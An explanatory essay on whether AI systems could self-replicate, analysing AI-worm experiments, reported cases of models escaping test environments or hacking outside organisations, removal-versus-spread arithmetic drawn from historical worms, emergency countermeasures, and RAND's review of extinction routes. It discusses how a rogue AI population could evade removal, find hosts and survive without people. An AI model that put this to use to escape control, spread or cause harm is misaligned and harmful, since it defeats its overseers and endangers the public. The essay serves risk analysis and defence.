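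Model size also limits where an AI system can copy itself. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), consultant Adrian Saxton describes running a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights at home on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's test of a model 26 times smaller than the one on the television boxes. Still, a single 4-gigabyte device can't run a much larger model, so a capable replicator would have to keep a group of devices working together.

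A large population of such groups would still have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them cheap television boxes. Two million devices, divided into groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. They estimated that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as many as 40 H100 chips. At the speed they measured, the total would be closer to 52,000.

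METR's threshold for a dangerous rogue population was 10,000 H100 chips, 250 times the computing power a worm would gain by taking over every device in one of the largest networks of its kind. Such a worm could spy on people, send spam or knock websites offline, as criminals already do with hijacked devices, but it would have less computing power than many start-ups can rent.

By early December 2026, no small model was publicly known to have completed the whole replication cycle on its own hardware. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

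### What the critics dispute

The sharpest critic was Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. He said the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. In his view, the experiments were "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the claim in the headline.

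He is right that nobody showed a model copying itself across household devices. The model that moved did not direct anything. A different model, which stayed in place, directed the worm. The title of the post says only that AI models "may be capable" of this, but many readers will have thought it had happened.

His complaint about hacking is less damaging. Zhou and Freeman left that step out, but Palisade and the researchers behind the June worm had already found in tests that AI agents could break into poorly protected machines. Kimwolf's two million devices are evidence that such machines are common. It remains unproven that one small model could do both jobs, since being able to do each separately does not guarantee being able to do them together.

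An experiment that orders a model to spread doesn't test whether the model would decide to escape, so the complaint about agency is fair if that is the worry. But the order is realistic if the worry is that a criminal will release a worm, because the criminal would give the same one.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from two critics. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv thought the tests were too simplified to show self-replication. Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register accused Anthropic of stoking fear about a threat that does not exist yet. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for when a new ability appears.

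Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells access to models kept on its own servers and the warning is about open-weight models that compete with them. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, but the company also published the facts that its critics use against it, including the missing login and the separate server.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Worms have spread through badly protected devices for years without any AI, and they spread faster because a small program copies in moments, while a model takes up gigabytes. But an AI worm could work out how to run on a device its makers had never seen. This advantage matters most where defenders have already blocked the easy ways in, a case the October experiments did not test.

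### Models that got out of their tests

Futurism reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic, a preview version of the company's Mythos model had escaped from an isolated test environment, gained access to the internet and sent a message. Futurism was sceptical and described Anthropic's presentation of the model as hype. If the account is accurate, the model got past a barrier meant to contain it, which is one of the steps in self-replication. Sending a message is still much easier than moving a very large file of weights and finding enough chips to run it.

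Two more serious cases followed in July. An OpenAI model broke into two outside companies, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during internal testing, as Common Dreams reported.

OpenAI's model got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's models already had internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests. The models treated real organisations' computers as part of the exercise.

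Anthropic's case is poor evidence that the models wanted to escape, because they were doing the task they believed they had. A person who hacked a real company after the same briefing would have made the same mistake. The case is stronger evidence of ability than any laboratory test, because the researchers had not weakened these targets in advance. The AI companies were also testing the models without the safeguards they add for the public, so the results reflect what the underlying models can do.

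The July incident also weakens the common reassurance that models replicate only when someone tells them to. That reassurance assumes that instructions given for a test will affect only the test, and in July they had effects outside it. If the exercise had been to copy a model onto as many machines as possible, the same misunderstanding could have released a worm.

The July cases were break-ins, and neither is known to have left a copy of a model running outside its developer's control. There is no public record of an AI system copying its own weights out of a company and keeping itself running against the company's wishes. This is fairly good evidence that no large population of escaped copies exists, because somebody would probably notice the chips, money and network traffic that thousands of copies would use. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden a single copy on a private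 computer.

Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models do not need to escape from a laboratory, because people around the world have already downloaded their weights. They would need only to be able to keep running and spreading after the people who started them stopped helping. The June worm did this for a week at a time, but on 33 machines where nobody else had to remove it to do their work.

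## Can replicators be removed faster than they spread?

On a real network, the owners of the machines, software companies and the police would all try to remove an AI worm. Whether they succeed depends mainly on how fast they remove copies and how fast the worm makes new ones. The same arithmetic applies to computer worms, germs and microscopic machines.

### Two rates and a ceiling

Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate b, and defenders remove copies at a rate d, both measured per copy per day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

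N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

A copy lasts 1 ÷ d days on average and makes b new copies a day, so it makes an average of R = b ÷ d new copies in its lifetime. The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller.

A replicator that doubles every three days when nobody removes it has a copying rate b of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day. The population shrinks only if defenders push the removal rate d above 0.23 a day, so that copies last less than about 4.3 days on average. This means removing half of any batch of copies in less than three days, the time the batch would take to double.

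This assumes that there is always another suitable machine to copy to. If only K machines are suitable, more and more attempts will reach machines that already have a copy, and the rate of successful copying falls to b × (1 − N ÷ K). Growth stops when that rate equals d, which happens at

N = K × (1 − d ÷ b) = K × (1 − 1 ÷ R)

With 20,000 suitable machines and copies that last ten days on average, the population settles at about 11,300. If defenders cut the average life to five days, it settles at about 2,700, which is three-quarters lower. To eliminate the replicator, they would have to cut the average life to 4.3 days.

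A cleaned machine can be infected again until defenders repair the fault that let the copy in. The repair takes the machine out of K. If copies last ten days, R starts at 2.3, and the number of copies begins to fall once defenders have repaired about 57 percent of the machines, even if they clean the rest no faster than before. Vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone for the same reason.

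### What stopped earlier worms

The Morris worm, released on the evening of 2 November 1988, was the first worm to cause widespread disruption. According to *The Morris Worm*, an anniversary article, it hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. It exploited faults in two common programs, guessed passwords, and used lists of other computers that each machine trusted (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). Programmers at Berkeley published a stopgap within 12 hours and had fixes for all the faults by the next evening. Some sites had unplugged their computers for protection, which delayed the instructions for removing the worm.

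That was a small network, and the worm could run on only two families of computer. Code Red, in July 2001, attacked Microsoft's web-server software, which many people were running without realising it. The first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses. Someone then released a version that chose addresses at random. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that this version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July.

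That outbreak ended because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, not because defenders stopped it. When the worm started again on 1 August, it was active at about 275,000 addresses within a day. Microsoft had published a patch more than three weeks before the July outbreak. Restarting a computer cleared the worm from memory, but an unpatched machine could catch it again, and many did while their owners were installing the patch.

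Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of the infected machines every day to see how many had the repair. In the last week of July, although the worm's expected return was already in the news, the share with the repair rose by only about 1.5 percent a day. It went from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had come back. By mid-August, owners had repaired about 66 percent of the affected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13 percent in China.

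Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had been available for six months. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service. Security companies were still recording Slammer traffic in 2016.

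Mirai appeared in August 2016 and infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying factory-set passwords. It infected more than 64,500 devices in 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change the password, so the device could be infected again. The formula with the ceiling predicts this levelling off when defenders keep removing copies.

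The table compares the early doubling times of these worms with that of the AI worm that researchers tested in June 2026. Removal alone would have stopped the growth only if copies had survived, on average, for less than the time in the last column.

| Worm | Early doubling time | Average life needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 2 hours | Under 3 hours |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | Under 53 minutes |
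| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| Mirai, 2016 | 76 minutes | Under 110 minutes |
| AI worm on a test network, 2026 | 39 hours | Under 56 hours |

The figures for Morris and the AI worm are averages calculated from the number of machines they reached, so both probably spread faster at first. No team of people could have cleaned machines quickly enough to stop Slammer, and Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Where defenders made progress, they did so mostly by repairing machines and blocking traffic, which lower K and b, rather than by removing copies faster than the worm made them.

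### Suppression is easier than eradication

Defenders suppress a replicator if they keep its population small or harmless for as long as they continue the effort. They eradicate it only if no copy remains that could start spreading again. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, is the best-documented case of suppression without eradication.

Every day, infected computers checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. The criminals behind the worm could send instructions by registering any one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all. A group of companies and researchers did so from early 2009, apart from two lapses in March that let the criminals update some of the machines. The update raised the number of addresses to 50,000 a day and allowed infected machines to pass instructions directly to one another. The group still eventually cut the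 criminals off from most of the network.

The worm itself went on spreading. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked it in 62 countries and found that infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because Conficker had run out of vulnerable machines. After that, the number of infections fell by a median of 37 percent a year. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. At that rate of decline, a million copies would take about 30 years to fall to one.

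Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there than elsewhere. They suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything. But neglected machines pick up other infections. Between 6 and 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records, depending on how closely the researchers matched the dates.

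The defence against Conficker worked because the infected machines depended on instructions from outside. A worm that runs its own AI model on the machines it takes over can choose its next step locally, so defenders could not disable it by blocking a list of addresses. They could still interfere with messages between copies, which would make it harder for the copies to work together.

AI models are also harder to eradicate because d applies only to running copies, not to stored weights. Health workers eradicated smallpox partly because the virus had no natural host except people and its victims were easy to recognise. Nobody could track down every stored file in the same way, so the most defenders can realistically do is keep R below 1 among running copies.

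### A worm that looks for another way in

A single patch protected a machine from Slammer, but an AI worm could try other vulnerabilities. Suppose three unrelated vulnerabilities each affect 30 percent of machines. A worm that can exploit only one of them can reach 30 percent of machines, and patching that vulnerability everywhere stops it. If the worm can exploit all three, it can reach about 66 percent, and it can still reach 51 percent after one vulnerability is patched everywhere.

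The Morris worm already combined several methods, but its author had to write them all in advance. An AI worm might find new ones after its release. People did this for Mirai in November 2016, when they gave one variant a way to infect a different set of home routers. The number of infected devices rose to a peak of 600,000. Deutsche Telekom, a German network operator whose customers had lost service, repaired its routers soon afterwards, and by late February 2017 the worldwide total had fallen to about 100,000. Other operators probably acted too, since infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent between September and February.

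A new way of breaking into machines helps a worm only until people repair the fault it exploits. If a worm finds one new fault a month, each fault opens up 100,000 machines, and owners take three months to repair each one, then about 300,000 machines are open at any time. If repairs take a week, about 23,000 are. To keep its numbers up, the worm has to find faults as quickly as people repair them, so faster repairs offset a worm's greater skill at finding faults.

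Defenders can use AI to find faults and to write and test repairs, but each device still has to install them. Many computers and phones now install repairs automatically, which few did in 2001, but cheap devices often no longer get updates from a manufacturer. A repair written by AI may never reach those devices, and the only remedy may be for the internet provider to block them or the owner to unplug them.

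The AI worm's size slows its spread. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight. That is about 12 million times the size of Slammer, and sending it over a connection of 10 megabits a second would take an hour. Directing several weak machines from one powerful one would avoid some of these transfers but give defenders a single target. On cheap household devices, Zhou and Freeman expected the population to take several days to double.

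An AI worm that took several days to double would be slow for a worm, but many owners take longer than that to repair their machines. If owners removed it at the rate they repaired machines in July 2001, about 1.5 percent a day, each copy would last about two months. With a doubling time of three days, R would be about 15. The slow spread would help only if defenders used the time to organise a faster response than waiting for each owner to act.

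### How many machines could run a capable model

An AI worm also needs machines powerful enough to run its model, and the number of such machines depends heavily on the model's size. The estimates below could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

A model with a few billion weights fits in the memory of most recent computers. Microsoft said in 2025 that more than 1.4 billion devices ran Windows each month. If a third of them have enough memory and speed, there are more than 400 million possible hosts, not counting Macs and phones. But models this small have not been reliable enough to complete the whole replication cycle.

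The Qwen model that copied itself in a third of Palisade Research's attempts has 27 billion weights. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 14 gigabytes, so they just fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Manufacturers sold roughly 40 million desktop graphics cards in 2025. If five years' worth of these cards are still in use and one in ten has enough memory, about 20 million machines could run the model at a useful speed.

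To run a model with several hundred billion weights, a worm would need roughly a server with eight data-centre chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would fill about two million such servers. Most AI chips are in guarded data centres, where professionals monitor the machines and someone pays for every hour of use.

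Only some of these machines would be vulnerable. At Conficker's peak, infections equaled about 0.1 percent of the number of broadband subscribers in the median country and over 1 percent in the worst affected. These are hourly counts, so they leave out infected machines that were switched off. An AI worm that took over 1 percent of the 20 million machines with suitable graphics cards would have 200,000 hosts. Each has roughly a tenth of the computing power of an H100, so together they would match about 20,000 H100s, twice METR's threshold for a dangerous population. If the worm took over only 0.1 percent, it would have a fifth of the threshold amount.

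Good gaming computers therefore matter much more than television boxes, which would provide little computing power even in the millions. But the estimate for gaming computers assumes they are always on and nobody notices. A graphics card at full power is hot and noisy and makes games run badly, so many owners would investigate. The count also leaves out the hidden clusters that METR imagined, where rogue agents would pay for their chips, so no owner would have a reason to complain. Investigators would have to find those through payments, electricity use or informers.

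Even the larger population would have much less computing power than defenders have. The world's AI chips in early 2026 had about 750 times the computing power of 20,000 H100s, so 1 percent of them would have more than seven times the worm's. That would help defenders search for faults and infected machines, but they would still need permission to enter and repair millions of private computers.

### Emergency measures and what they would cost

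If ordinary removal failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research institute, examines three of them. It covers only global measures that the United States might carry out quickly by itself. It also assumes that the AI system has spread or is about to spread worldwide, can function without human maintenance, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

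The most destructive measure would be exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse from each can induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But the strongest pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 weapons, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected targets.

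The explosions could wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. The attack would happen only once, so if it destroyed 99 percent of the copies, a population that doubled every three days could recover in about 20 days, provided enough working machines remained. Vermeer concluded that the option was probably not viable.

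A second possibility is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that data should follow. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
- The United States could try to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters on US territory. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
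- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

Any of these would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, industrial systems and military communications. A long shutdown without preparation could therefore do great harm even if it worked.

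In the model, a shutdown lowers b but leaves d unchanged. If it stopped all copying among 200,000 infected machines, and people then removed a tenth of the remaining copies each day, the last copy would disappear after nearly four months. People would have to organise the cleanup without the internet. A smaller version of this problem occurred in 1988, when sites that had disconnected themselves were slow to receive the cure.

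The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could multiply and use up the computing power it needs. Others, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would search for infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them. They could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to compete for each machine. But a program independent enough to beat a capable AI might be hard to control, and restricting it enough to control it might make it too weak.

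The Welchia worm was a simple attempt at this in 2003. It broke into computers infected with another worm, Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. But its traffic overloaded networks, including one that the US Navy used. Welchia's author seems to have meant well, but the people running those networks had to treat it as another attack.

Vermeer considers AI tools the most likely of the three to work, though still speculative, and concludes that none would be a reliable answer to an AI that had spread around the world. But the study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre or separating an infected network from the rest. These do far less damage and would work if people knew where the copies were. However, many countries would have to use them at the same time, which is hard to arrange after the emergency has started.

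RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was responsible, because the answer affected how they should deal with other countries. Replicators can keep spreading during such an investigation, and a population that doubles every three days becomes about five times as large in a week. Resilient infrastructure and a response plan made in advance also emerged as priorities.

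### What a replicator needs in order to outlast removal

A replicator needs very little ability to survive somewhere. The Conficker worm could not plan or learn, and its owners had abandoned it, but it still lasted for years on computers that nobody looked after. An AI worm could probably do the same once it could run on ordinary hardware and repeat the whole replication process without a central server.

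It is much harder for the worm to grow while people are seriously trying to remove it. It would need to find new ways into machines about as fast as people closed the old ones, using hardware good enough to run the model that finds them. Defenders would also have far more computing power. No experiment has tested an AI system under these conditions. If a small model became much better at finding security flaws than the tools defenders use, removal could fail for a long time, especially on devices that no longer receive security updates.

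The removal rate also depends on what the replicator does. Owners repaired Code Red's targets faster after the worm returned, and Deutsche Telekom acted when its customers lost service, but few people bothered to remove Conficker once it was harmless. A worm that stays quiet will probably last longer, but it does little damage in the meantime. One that steals money or disrupts hospitals gives people a reason to accept expensive countermeasures. A worm might also hide until it had spread widely and then attack, in which case there would be no early warning like the heat that Freitas expected to reveal grey goo.

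Even if a replicator spread faster than it could be removed, its numbers would not determine whether it could kill everyone. The Slammer worm doubled about twelve times as fast as Freitas's grey goo, and defenders failed to contain it, but it could not directly harm a human body. An AI population on 200,000 gaming computers could commit fraud and attack networks on a large scale, but to kill large numbers of people it would need control of dangerous equipment, or people willing to build a weapon for it.

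However, an established population could become more dangerous without growing. Conficker's controllers used their brief access in 2009 to install a program that sold fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. An AI worm that had survived on neglected machines could replace its model with a better one in the same way, so defenders cannot assume that a population they have stopped trying to remove will stay as weak as it was.

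## Could a population of machines survive without people?

An AI worm on neglected computers still depends on people to run the power stations, mend the cables and make new parts. If everyone died, most of those computers would lose power within days or weeks. A software replicator could therefore badly disrupt civilisation and still be unable to outlast it. A mirror bacterium does not depend on people, so it could keep replicating after they died.

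AI Impacts concludes that an AI which suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few important companies at each stage, and engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience. An AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice a private chip factory or power grid much more easily than they would notice a lie about the AI's goals.

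An AI could get round this by waiting until machines were able to do the work that people do now, or it might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts compares the second case to murder-suicide. It thinks an AI with long-term goals would usually want to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals would have less reason to seek power. The exception is an AI like the one Ricón imagined, whose goal is to make Earth uninhabitable.

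A reader of the AI Impacts essay objected that it overlooks obvious partial solutions. Salvaging existing chips is probably one of them. An AI running 10,000 H100s that each last six years would need about 1,700 replacements a year. The world's stock of chips is equivalent to some 15 million H100s, and if only 1 percent were still usable, the spares would last 90 years. The 10,000 chips and their cooling would draw roughly 15 megawatts, which a 75-megawatt solar farm with enough batteries could supply.

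So the AI could wait to make chips after people died, but it would need robots that could keep one solar farm and one data centre working, fetch spares from elsewhere, and build the rest of an industrial economy before the spares ran out. That is much less work than running the world economy, but no existing robots could do it.

### NASA's self-copying factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to work out what a machine economy would have to contain. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the group's design for a factory on the Moon that could build more factories. It would start with lunar soil rather than the finished parts von Neumann had given his machine.

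A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed". Robots would level the ground and melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor about 120 metres across. Other robots would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract metals and other elements. Machines would cast and cut these into parts for assembly robots to put together. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

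After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tons of the kinds of components it is built from each year, enough for one copy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the one-year copying time was a trial figure and the design a proof of principle. That time may be optimistic, since Freitas and Merkle later plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, and their trend line gives about ten years for a 100-ton replicator.

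A factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary also count the information needed to control the work. They cite earlier estimates that non-replicating space factories could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. The remaining 4 to 10 percent, sometimes called "vitamin parts", includes microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. Freitas and Zachary suggest sending such parts from Earth, at least at first.

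Closing the gap is difficult because a machine that makes the missing part has parts of its own, and the factory has to be able to make those too. If each part in the design requires r new parts on average, the final number of parts is the original number multiplied by

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The design doubles in size when r is 0.5 and becomes ten times as large when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, it never closes. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. Freitas and Zachary found no law against complete closure, but wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

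The world economy already has complete closure, because its workers and machines together make every machine it uses. The difficulty is removing the workers. NASA's team was willing to let people on Earth control the lunar factory remotely. A population of AI copies could direct the work itself, but would have too few machines to carry it out.

### Why 95 percent closure still leaves a population dependent

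Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95 percent of its own mass and copies itself once a year. Each copy needs 5 tons of parts from outside. The first doubling takes 5 tons, but the tenth adds 512 factories and takes 2,560 tons. The supplier has to double its shipments every year.

If the supplier sends only 50 tons of parts a year, the population can add just ten factories a year, however many it already has. If the supplier stops, the population shrinks as old factories wear out. If each factory lasts 20 years, 1,024 factories would need about 256 tons of outside parts a year to maintain their number.

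At closure C, a factory can build 1 ÷ (1 − C) tons of new factory for each ton supplied from outside. That is 20 tons at 95 percent closure and 100 tons at 99 percent. But growth depends on outside supplies until C reaches 1.

A stockpile of the parts they could not make could let the machines survive without people for a while. If those parts were only 0.1 percent of the mass, a 100-ton factory would need 100 kilograms of them, and 1,000 tons would be enough for 10,000 factories. Machines that started with a large store of chips would have several years to learn to make their own.

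### How fast robots could build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated the speed of this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers. They estimate that the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year if AI could do all the thinking and the machinery were no better than today's. In the third stage, very small machines that build with atomic precision might double in number in days or weeks.

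*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the same three stages, including the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would impose. The weekly figure depends on machines like Drexler's, which nobody has built, so the yearly figure is more useful for judging the danger from robots and factories of ordinary size.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result by another method. It uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now.

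A rough calculation gives some support to both estimates. Suppose an economy needs k dollars' worth of buildings and equipment to produce one dollar of output a year, loses a share d of them to wear each year, and spends all its output on replacing and adding to them. It then grows at a rate of

1 ÷ k − d

In rich countries k, the ratio of capital to annual output, is about 3. If all output is reinvested and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the economy grows about 28 percent a year and doubles in two and a half years. But much of that capital is housing, which robots do not need. With k at 1.5 and wear at 10 percent, the doubling time is about 15 months. A doubling time of about a year is therefore plausible for an economy that has no people to feed or house. The calculation assumes that robots can already do every job, so it does not show how soon such an economy could start.

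The energy supply would have to grow as fast as the factories. Freitas and Zachary calculated that if every new machine immediately helped to build the next, the lunar factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. At 1.7 megawatts for each 100 tons of yearly output, this would take about 70 terawatts, or three and a half times as much power as people use now. If output only doubled each year, it would be about 13 million tons after 18 years.

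Space would also limit growth. Freitas and Merkle point out that when identical factories spread over a surface, those in the middle are soon surrounded, and only those at the edge have room to add copies beside them. The population then grows with the square of time instead of doubling at a steady rate. Machines on Earth could avoid this for a while by transporting materials and starting new sites far apart.

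Actual robot production is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all kinds of robot. It estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers would currently limit humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. These are the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Suppliers can make more, but new factories take time to build.

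Those figures imply that manufacturers now make about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching 100 million a year would take about 38 years if production doubled every three years, but only 12 or 13 if it doubled every year. The timing therefore depends largely on how soon robots become good enough to speed up their own production.

### Ten years, fifty years or never

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI, which could keep multiplying even if every person died, might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with her in Asterisk, put the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

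Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mainly their intelligence, so better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot with an elbow motor that fails every week would be useless in most jobs, however good its software.

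Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread. But he accepts that cheap, durable robots with clumsy hands could do a lot if people redesigned the machinery around them, for example with bigger knobs.

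He expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people, with companies buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring a person for the rest. This is the closure problem again, with labour as the missing part. The remaining work is also spread around the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks, just as language models took over many kinds of writing and coding at about the same time.

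Chip factories depend on skills that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by the time machines might have to manage without people, because automating the work is profitable. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Cotra also expects future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error.

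Cotra has the better argument about incentives in chip making, where a shortage of skilled workers makes automation valuable. Her argument is weaker for the many ordinary suppliers further up the chain, who would gain less from replacing their last few workers. AI's enormous progress in mathematics and software during 2026 supports her view that intelligence will not be the obstacle for long, but it is little evidence of how long a robot's motors and fingers will last.

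She also mentions a route that avoids large robots. Very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research, carried out by people and robots, until it had designed tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. These machines would not need most of today's supply chain. Lee thinks this route could take decades to develop, and it is open to the same doubts as grey goo, which also depends on machines no one has built.

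### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, who wrote RAND's study of emergency measures, also led its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. His team asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to find such a scenario involving nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

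They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Fires from the attack would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The team considered cases where a government gives AI a part in the launch decision, AI deceives the people in charge, or AI takes control without permission. Some people would probably survive in each case.

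Disease came closer to causing extinction. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent. The team thought a combination of engineered germs might approach this. But some communities would isolate themselves, so AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who maintained its power supply and computers had died. By then, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable's account of the report, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). RAND could not rule out this scenario or determine whether it was a likely extinction risk.

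The climate route was the most clearly lethal. A few hundred million tons of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Somebody would have to make that much gas without anyone finding out in time, and RAND was unsure how AI would help.

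The report lists four things AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, because it would need all four abilities and would still face large practical obstacles. He did not rule it out, since developers are already making AI more independent and have seen models deceive people. Someone might create a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

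The third requirement, survival without human maintainers, seems too strict for the climate route. Once the gases were in the air, they would keep heating the planet even if every machine stopped working. The Sociable's list of what the report considers necessary for that particular scenario does not include this requirement. An AI that did not care about its own future could therefore do without self-sufficiency if it could finish releasing the gases before society collapsed. With disease, the AI would need to last long enough to reach the survivors.

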